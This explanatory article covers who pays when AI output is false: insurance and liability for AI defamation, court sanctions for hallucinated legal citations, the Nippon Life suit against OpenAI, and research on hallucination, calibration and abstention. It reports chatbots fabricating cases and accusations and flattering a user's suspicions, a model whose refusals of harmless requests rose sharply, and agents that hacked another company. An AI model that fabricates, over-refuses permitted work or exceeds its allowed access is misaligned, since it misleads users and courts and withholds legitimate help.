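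Someone who suspects that a chatbot is accusing them of a crime will probably open an account to check. OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration of claims relating to its services "regardless of when the claim arose," so opening an account could affect an existing claim. Users can opt out with an online form within 30 days, and a potential plaintiff should do this before anything else. Microsoft also let users reject changes to its arbitration clause, but only by sending a signed notice by US mail.

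### What insurance covers

Most American businesses have commercial general liability insurance. The standard policy covers accidents such as a customer slipping on a wet floor, and also "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel. The insurer normally pays for lawyers as well. This can be worth more than the cover for damages, since a defendant would otherwise have to pay its lawyers even if it won.

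The standard policy excludes statements the business knew were false. It also generally doesn't cover libel by publishers, broadcasters and companies that provide internet search or content. A newspaper or an AI developer therefore usually needs a media liability policy, which covers defamation in its published work. Under many of these policies, legal fees reduce the amount left to pay a judgment. Private individuals often have no cover, because ordinary homeowner's insurance covers defamation only if the owner bought it as an extra.

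Older policies don't mention generative AI, which generally helps the policyholder because libel cover doesn't usually depend on how the business wrote the sentence. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. One removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. Each insurer decides whether to add an exclusion, so two businesses with otherwise identical policies may have very different protection.

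The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Insurers are cautious partly because thousands of businesses can use the same faulty model and might all make claims at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having the same accident in the same year.

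A broad exclusion could also apply to work done mostly by people. If a reporter asked a chatbot for background, then wrote and edited the article alone, the insurer might still argue that a false sentence in it resulted from the use of AI. Courts usually interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favor, but "any actual or alleged use" is fairly clear.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 a startup called Armilla began offering businesses such a policy through Lloyd's of London. According to the *Financial Times*, it would pay if an AI tool's accuracy had fallen well below its initial level. A policy like that may not help much with fabrications, because a model can defame someone even if its accuracy hasn't fallen.

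### A $500,000 judgment

Suppose the roofer proves that the marketplace was negligent and wins $500,000 for lost business. The marketplace uses a developer's model under terms like OpenAI's from May 2025, and paid $40,000 for it over the previous year. The marketplace also has a $1 million media insurance policy with a $50,000 deductible, the part of a loss that it pays itself. The example leaves out legal fees.

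1. **The policy has no AI exclusion.** The marketplace pays $50,000 and its insurer pays $450,000. The insurer can then try to recover from the developer in the marketplace's place, but it has no better rights than its customer. The developer didn't promise accurate output, and its indemnity doesn't cover defamation. Even if the insurer proved some other breach of contract, it could recover at most $40,000, unless the developer was grossly negligent or acted willfully.
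2. **The policy excludes generative AI.** The marketplace pays the full $500,000, and its claim against the developer is just as weak.
3. **The roofer sues the developer instead and wins.** The $40,000 limit doesn't apply to him, so the developer pays $500,000. It then demands the money from the marketplace under the customer's indemnity, which has no limit. California courts tend to interpret a general indemnity narrowly when the company asking for payment was itself actively negligent, so the marketplace has a reasonable defense. If it loses, its insurer may also refuse to pay, because many policies exclude liability that a business took on only by contract.
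4. **The marketplace has no cover and goes bankrupt.** If creditors leave $100,000 for the roofer, he is still owed $400,000. He can pursue the developer for it, but only by proving that the developer was at fault too.

| Situation | Marketplace | Insurer | Developer | Roofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment against marketplace, no AI exclusion | $50,000 | $450,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Judgment against marketplace, AI exclusion | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
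| Judgment against developer, indemnity enforced, no insurance payment | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Judgment against developer, indemnity not enforced | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Judgment against bankrupt marketplace, no claim against developer | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

The table assumes that the marketplace recovers nothing from the developer under their contract. If it recovered the full $40,000, it would still bear $460,000 of the loss in the second row.

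A freelance writer who published the same accusation would be in a worse position. On a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan, the writer could recover at most a year's fees, $240, from OpenAI under its consumer terms, and probably only through arbitration. Without insurance, the writer would have to pay the rest of the roofer's damages personally.

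## Lawyers and litigants who file invented citations

When a lawyer's brief cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the opposing side has strong reason to look it up. The judge can then impose a sanction, a penalty for misconduct in the case, without anyone filing a new lawsuit. Courts have dealt with far more of these filings than defamation suits over AI output.

Most invented citations attribute opinions to real judges but accuse nobody. Some filings are worse, such as one in a New Mexico murder appeal. ChatGPT made up police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who filed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Defamation law would rarely help a police officer misquoted like this, because a legal privilege generally protects what lawyers and parties write in court papers about the case.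 The main remedy is the court's power to punish whoever filed the invented material.

### Why the person who signs pays

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing. The signer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," they believe the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989) that the signer can't delegate this duty, so it is no defense that a chatbot or a colleague supplied the citation. Since a 1993 amendment, the signer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

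Under Rule 11, a judge who acts without a request from the other side can order a fine but not payment of the opponent's legal fees. The rule also doesn't cover motions about the exchange of evidence. Judges can fill these gaps with their inherent power to manage their cases, but they generally must find bad faith or something close to it. Section 1927 of Title 28 of the US Code also lets them charge a lawyer personally for the extra costs of dragging out a case "unreasonably and vexatiously," though most courts don't apply it to people who represent themselves.

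Lawyers also have professional duties to be competent, to be candid with the court and to supervise the people who work for them. State bars and courts enforce these duties and can suspend a lawyer's license. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies them to generative AI and tells managers to set clear policies on its use, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

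The best argument for penalizing the signer is that a lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that if the signer doesn't check, the work falls on opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. The argument is weaker for people without lawyers, who often can't afford a commercial legal database and may not know that chatbots invent cases.

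### How *Mata v. Avianca* went wrong

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a 2019 flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late. His lawyers then had several chances to catch the error:

1. Steven Schwartz, who was doing the research, asked ChatGPT for cases showing that Avianca's bankruptcy had extended the deadline. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. ChatGPT invented at least six decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but used it anyway. A search of a complete database would have shown that it didn't exist.
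2. Schwartz couldn't practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, which they filed on March 1, 2023. LoDuca hadn't read any of the cases. If he had tried to, he would have found the problem.
3. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't locate most of the cases. The two lawyers could have checked and withdrawn the brief at this point, but they did neither.
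4. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the decisions. Schwartz got the text from ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed it. Castel later described the legal analysis in the *Varghese* text as "gibberish," so a careful reading would have raised the alarm. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and received a yes, but that was no check at all.

The lawyers admitted using ChatGPT only after Castel threatened sanctions. On June 22, he fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply. Castel dismissed the suit the same day because it was filed too late, so the invented cases probably did Mata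 little harm.

### How the penalties grew

The $5,000 fine attracted worldwide attention, but later penalties have been much larger.

| Case | Problem in the filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | At least six nonexistent cases | $5,000, owed jointly by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, May 2025 | About 9 of 27 citations wrong | About $31,100 in costs, owed by two firms |
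| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | Invented citations in two motions | No fine; public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, September 2025 | 21 of 23 quotations from cases invented | $10,000, with notice to the state bar |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | Nonexistent cases, later deleted without a proper correction | $110,204.38 |
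| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, March 2026 | More than two dozen false or misdescribed citations | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the opponents' fees |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | AI errors corrected without admitting the use of AI | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from that court |

In *Lacey*, a lawyer at one firm used Google's Gemini and two legal research products to outline a brief, and a second firm built the outline into the filing without knowing that AI had helped write it. Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of the case for the court, asked about two citations. The firms sent a new version that still contained errors. Wilner wrote that the false authorities had nearly persuaded him. He might have ruled on law that didn't exist, which is a stronger reason for a penalty than wasted time.

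The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* were defending Alabama's former prisons chief. One of them had used ChatGPT to add citations to a colleague's drafts and hadn't checked them. Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned three lawyers under her inherent power because Rule 11 didn't cover the motions. She also ordered them to give copies of her ruling to their other clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers, since there had already been so many similar cases.

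In *Noland*, a California appeals court refused to make the lawyer pay his opponents' legal fees because they hadn't noticed the fabrications either. The ruling rewards opponents who check citations, but whoever files a fabrication still benefits most if it goes unnoticed.

According to Vaquill, the Oregon case *Couvrette* has the largest combined total of fines and fee awards for a US lawyer in Charlotin's database. The court found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported, and called this a cover-up. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* responded to objections about invented quotations by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases. He paid $2,500. Fee awards probably explain part of the difference between the two amounts, but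 penalties for similar conduct are clearly very uneven.

Six-figure penalties are also rare. Vaquill counted 587 US entries in the database that involved lawyers. Of those, 158 listed a penalty above $1, with a median of $3,000. A professional sanction was listed in 116 entries.

Candor often affects the size of the fine. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, a case covered in Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

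A court doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI, because the offense is citing law that doesn't exist. In a retaliation appeal in July 2026, the judges only suspected AI use but still imposed sanctions and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

The form of the penalty determines whether the opponent is compensated. A fine usually goes to the court, so an opponent who spent hours looking for nonexistent cases gets nothing. A fee award repays the opponent if the lawyer pays it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

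Removing a lawyer also affects the client, who has to pay a new one to learn the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a 2026 insurance dispute in which a federal judge in Massachusetts removed counsel and ordered costs of up to $10,000. A referral to the bar carries no immediate penalty but can end in suspension. In 2023, Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, after he failed to alert the court to fake cases and falsely blamed an intern.

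### The English cases

The High Court in London dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI to write the document. In *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited didn't exist.

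Dame Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, said the available penalties range from a public warning to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. She held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt but decided against proceedings, partly because the barrister was very junior. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. Earlier in *Ayinde*, another judge had ordered the barrister and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each toward the council's costs.

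English courts have continued to find these errors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 by including suspected cases from earlier years. According to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory."

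In an English case about a statement written in a real person's name, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. The officer was taken off frontline duty, according to Bot Mutiny.

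### Partners, clients, experts and judges

Courts can sanction supervisors for other lawyers' mistakes. One of the three lawyers sanctioned in *Johnson v. Dunn* led the practice group and hadn't checked the citations. The judge didn't sanction his firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and investigated promptly. The firm in *Leiske* also escaped a penalty. It had trained more than 200 employees, and the sanctioned lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. A written policy seems to protect a firm from sanctions more reliably than it prevents invented citations.

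Local lawyers who sign a brief written by colleagues elsewhere are in a similar position. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. That result is generous, because under Rule 11 a late draft doesn't excuse the person who signs it.

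Clients usually don't pay the fine, but they can lose the case. The New York judge who awarded the $39,000 had already ended that case as a sanction. A client who loses this way can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but has to prove that the original case had value. Mata would have struggled to prove that, because he had sued too late.

Experts who cite invented sources can damage the side that hired them. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota defended a law on election deepfakes with a declaration from a scholar of AI and misinformation. The declaration cited a study that didn't exist, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Volokh Conspiracy* (2024), and Eugene Volokh found a second one. The institute represented the law's challengers. The judge excluded the declaration from evidence in January 2025.

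Judges have made the same mistake without having to pay anything. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. The lawyers' clients paid for the work of finding the errors and had no one to recover the money from, because judges are immune from damages for their rulings.

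In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted with nonexistent cases in it. The wife had to appeal to get it overturned. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500.

### What the case count shows

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,203 matters on October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from that year. The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). These are mostly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. They include warnings as well as penalties, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

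When Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, 885 of the 1,492 US entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Self-represented people appeared in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and about three-quarters of state civil cases have at least one, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). Lou and Shin argue that these users give chatbots the disorganized, incomplete prompts most likely to cause errors, and are the least able to spot those errors. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), called it a scandal that AI tools had betrayed so many self-represented people.

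It is tempting to conclude from the rising count, as Manasco did, that sanctions don't work. But the count depends on how many filings people write with AI, how many of those contain a fabrication, and how many fabrications a court notices and writes about. Suppose that in one year people file 100,000 documents written with AI, 1% contain an invented case, and courts write about 10% of those. The database gains 100 entries. The next year, people file 400,000 such documents, but they check more carefully, so only 0.5% contain an invented case. Courts, now alert to the problem, write about 20% of them. The database gains 400 entries even though the error rate has halved. (All these numbers are invented.)

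Both AI use and detection have probably risen. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two studies flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented people, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. Nobody has a good measure of how many invented citations courts miss.

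Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a fall of about 19% from the first. He largely credits better AI models and doesn't consider hallucinated filings a major problem. He may be right, but late discoveries could still raise the third-quarter figure, and the 117 cases he had logged for the fourth quarter covered less than eight weeks. If better models did cause the fall, the fall is also weak evidence of whether sanctions work.

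Deterrence is easier to test by comparing similar courts before and after one raises its penalties, with some measure of AI use in each. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. These reports would help, but they would leave out the errors nobody caught.

### How often the tools get the law wrong

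The most familiar figure for hallucinations in specialized legal research tools, 17% to 33% of queries, comes from a study published in 2025. It tested products that search a legal database before answering, including some marketed as free of hallucinations. The tools have changed since, and no newer independent test of the same products appears to have replaced it. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most legal-technology vendors had made exaggerated claims about avoiding hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

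Courts still encounter errors from AI products sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant sold with the Westlaw legal database. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. In October, according to Demir, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Roughly 30 to 40 of the US lawyer entries name a product sold to lawyers, but most entries don't identify any tool, so they can't be used to determine which tool is safest.

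In a newer study of general chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Around 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models didn't match a real case. The share was 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o (from 2024) but 6.57% for GPT-5.1 (from late 2025). If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake, compared with about 22% at the 1.23% rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower these chances. GPT-5.1 is also no longer a current model.

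Those rates leave out real authorities cited for something they don't establish, an error found in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database. This error is harder to catch than an invented case because a search for the case name will find a real decision, so the filer has to read it.

In October 2026, Demir tested something close to this error by giving language models passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and asking what the cited case had decided. The models could choose one of five options or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct option, leaving only wrong ones. Six general language models picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were small, cheap models, and all with a reasoning setting ran on low effort, so the strongest systems might do better. But lawyers often have to ask about points for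 which no good authority exists, and these models often failed to recognize that no option was right.

AI can also check citations, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors but missed nearly half of the wrong page references, and judging by its overall score, only about two in five of its warnings were correct. A quarter of the citations in the test were false, far more than in most real briefs, so a lawyer using the system would probably see an even higher proportion of false alarms. Such a tool can help a lawyer decide which cases to read first, but it doesn't replace reading them.

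### Whether the toolmaker can be made to pay

Sanctions law doesn't ordinarily reach the company that developed the tool. Rule 11 covers lawyers, law firms and parties, Section 1927 covers people admitted to practice, and a software developer has no law license for a bar association to revoke. Someone who wants the developer to pay needs to file a separate suit.

The leading attempt comes from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which had to answer AI-written filings. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability-insurance claim against the company in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. She allegedly gave ChatGPT his letter and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. It answered yes, so she fired her lawyers and used it to try to reopen the case. According to Kalish, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT wrote more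 than 60 filings in two lawsuits, with one invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of the company's in-house lawyers.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. The insurer claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practiced law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

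Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible. OpenAI also argued that a system that predicts likely words can't have the knowledge or intent the claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the chats through its monitoring systems.

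Nippon's argument is weakest on whether OpenAI knew about the settlement. By Nippon's own account of Illinois law, inducing a breach of contract requires the defendant to know about the contract. Automated scanning of millions of conversations doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about this one. Nippon also cites OpenAI's description of its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked another company, but that description was of a different system doing a different task.

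The licensing claim avoids some of this difficulty. Nippon brought it under a law for unlicensed individuals, though Kalish considers the Illinois statute that bars corporations from providing legal services the obvious fit. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product design, because the system should have kept legal information separate from legal advice. That theory fits the facts better than one based on hallucination, since nearly all of Nippon's alleged costs came from the volume of filings and only one citation is said to be fake.

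The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. A win for Nippon would help people who have to answer AI-written lawsuits, but it wouldn't necessarily help a lawyer who had to pay a fine. No sanctioned lawyer appears to have sued an AI developer over a fine. If one did, the developer would point to contract terms that require users to check the output, and to the lawyer's own duty to read the cases. A lawyer misled by a promise of "hallucination-free" research would have a better claim. A self-represented person might be an even more sympathetic plaintiff. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

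### New rules on checking citations

Some judges responded to *Mata* by requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI, or to certify that they had checked its output. More recent proposals focus on the citations. In June 2026, the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to amendments under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings aren't fabricated, according to Demir. A change to Florida's rules requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited," as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. The state already requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI.

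One objection to AI certification rules is that Rule 11 and its state equivalents already cover fake cases. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it will probably do the same with a certificate. Rules that single out AI can also discourage lawyers from using helpful tools, and they vary so much between courts that a careful lawyer can break one by accident. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for its own cases and declined to adopt it. The court in *Lnu* required certification for two years, but only from the firm it had sanctioned.

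The Texas approach avoids some of these objections because it applies to every false citation, whether or not AI produced it. It could also help people without lawyers if the court puts the warning on the form they sign, since many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. It would help lawyers less, since they can hardly claim ignorance three years after *Mata*.

Shay Elbaum has proposed that filers attach copies of any unpublished decisions they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina. This would make many people look for the decision before filing, though the lawyers in *Mata* filed copies that ChatGPT had written. A link to the decision in a public database would be harder to fake and quicker for a judge to check, but it would depend on free access to court decisions, which is still incomplete. Liu and colleagues found that missing access caused some of their AI checker's failures. It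 also makes it harder for self-represented people to check citations.

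## What developers can do to prevent false statements about people

Users often have no easy way to check a chatbot's claims about a private person, so the developer usually has the best chance of stopping a false claim before anyone reads it. The developer can train the model to decline more questions, check answers against sources, or block some answers entirely. These measures also suppress some true answers, and a court deciding whether a chatbot had a reasonable alternative design would have to weigh that loss.

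### Why facts about private people are hard

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Kalai has published research for more than 20 years, so the internet has far more text about him than about most people.

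Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't infer a person's date of birth if the training text doesn't include it.

Kalai and his co-authors proved a link between a model's error rate and the facts that appear only once in its training text. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday. Of these, 80 million repeat the birthdays of well-known people such as Einstein, and 20 million are the only mention of that person's birthday. The share of one-off statements, which the paper calls the singleton rate, is then 20%. With at least 99% probability, the error rate on birthday questions satisfies:

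error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of statements, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If N is 100 million and δ is close to zero, the model gets at least about 18% of the questions wrong.

The number of people whose birthdays appear only once in the training text indicates how many people's birthdays the text leaves out. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are of people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appear. The model may have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but it can only guess those that never appear, with a 1 in 365 chance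 of being right.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The correct answers are random, so one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's.
- The training text contains no false statements.
- People come up in users' questions about as often as in the training text.
- There is only one way to state each fact.
- The model has been through only its initial training on a large body of text, which tends to leave it well calibrated.

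According to the paper, errors should be even more common when the training text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. The third assumption probably makes the result too optimistic for private people, because users ask about neighbors, prospective dates and job applicants whom the training text hardly mentions.

Accusations of crime aren't random, so they fit the theorem less well than birthdays do. Most people have no criminal record, and a model could learn that. But news reports often name ordinary people only because something bad happened, so a model may be fairly likely to follow an unfamiliar name with a crime story. This could partly explain why ChatGPT produced a murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, though nobody has shown that it does.

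The theorem also doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. As the paper points out, a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise returned "I don't know," would never fabricate anything, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for instance, should be correct. Calibration doesn't prevent errors by itself, because a model that guesses every stranger's birthday with 1/365 confidence is perfectly calibrated and nearly always wrong. It is useful because it lets the developer set a confidence threshold below which the model declines to answer.

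A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about private people. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, 900 about celebrities and 100 about private people. If 765 of the answers about celebrities and 35 of those about private people are right, 80% are right overall. But only 35% of the answers about private people are right, so a developer who relied on the average would let through many false ones.

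Later training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and his co-authors reprinted, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

Developers can estimate a model's confidence by, for example, asking it the same question several times. If it gives three different birthdays for one person, it is very likely guessing. This method misses errors the model repeats, such as the nonexistent *Rolling Stone* article that Google's AI cited against Robby Starbuck on several different dates.

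### Why most tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right, even if it is guessing a person's birthday.

Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions, and both can answer 70 correctly. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets three right. The second model scores higher, 73 points to 70, even though it gave 27 false answers and the first gave none.

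Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading rules might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing fabrications. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes the same criticism of existing benchmarks and introduces one that penalizes wrong answers.

Kalai and his co-authors propose telling the model in each question how confident it needs to be, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. The average score for answering is then:

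p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right is higher than the stated threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

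(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Stating the threshold allows one model to do well at every level, and lets an auditor test whether that model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. Without a stated threshold, either a cautious or a bold model could score best, depending on the hidden penalty for wrong answers. The paper proposes adding this scoring to established benchmarks because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

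The argument proves that guessing improves scores on most tests, but it doesn't show how much those tests affect the models people use. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer, whether or not the tests give credit for it.

### Training models to abstain

The most direct safeguard developers can use is to reward a model during training for declining questions it would probably get wrong. This works best when the model would otherwise guess, for example at a little-known person's date of birth. It doesn't prevent errors the model makes with high confidence, which may include combining true facts about two people into one biography.

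It also suppresses true answers. The table below assumes a perfectly calibrated model and 1,000 hypothetical questions about people: 600 that it can answer with 95% confidence, 200 with 80%, 100 with 60% and 100 with 30%.

| Threshold | True answers given | False answers given | True answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 820 | 180 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 790 | 110 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 730 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 570 | 30 | 250 |

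A threshold of 0.75 removes 70 false answers and only 30 true ones. Raising it to 0.9 removes 40 more false answers but also 160 more true ones, and 30 false answers still remain.

Training a model to abstain can make it decline more questions about things that don't exist without reducing its errors about real ones. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, tested Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a Swiss public research project. The smaller model abstained on 87% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 27% for the previous version. But it was still wrong on 71.5% of short factual questions about real things, almost exactly as often as before. Questions about private people are closer to the second kind, because private people are real but obscure.

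Meanwhile, the smaller model's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely looked risky rose from 3.6% to 81.5% during the later stages of training. Some of those requests were reasonable to refuse, so the authors consider the rise more meaningful than the final figure. The requests weren't specifically about private people, but the results show that a model can refuse far more often and still fabricate.

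### Current error rates

A low error rate may mean that a model is accurate or that it rarely answers, so test results are hard to interpret unless they separate wrong answers from refusals.

Artificial Analysis' October 2026 benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so it got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

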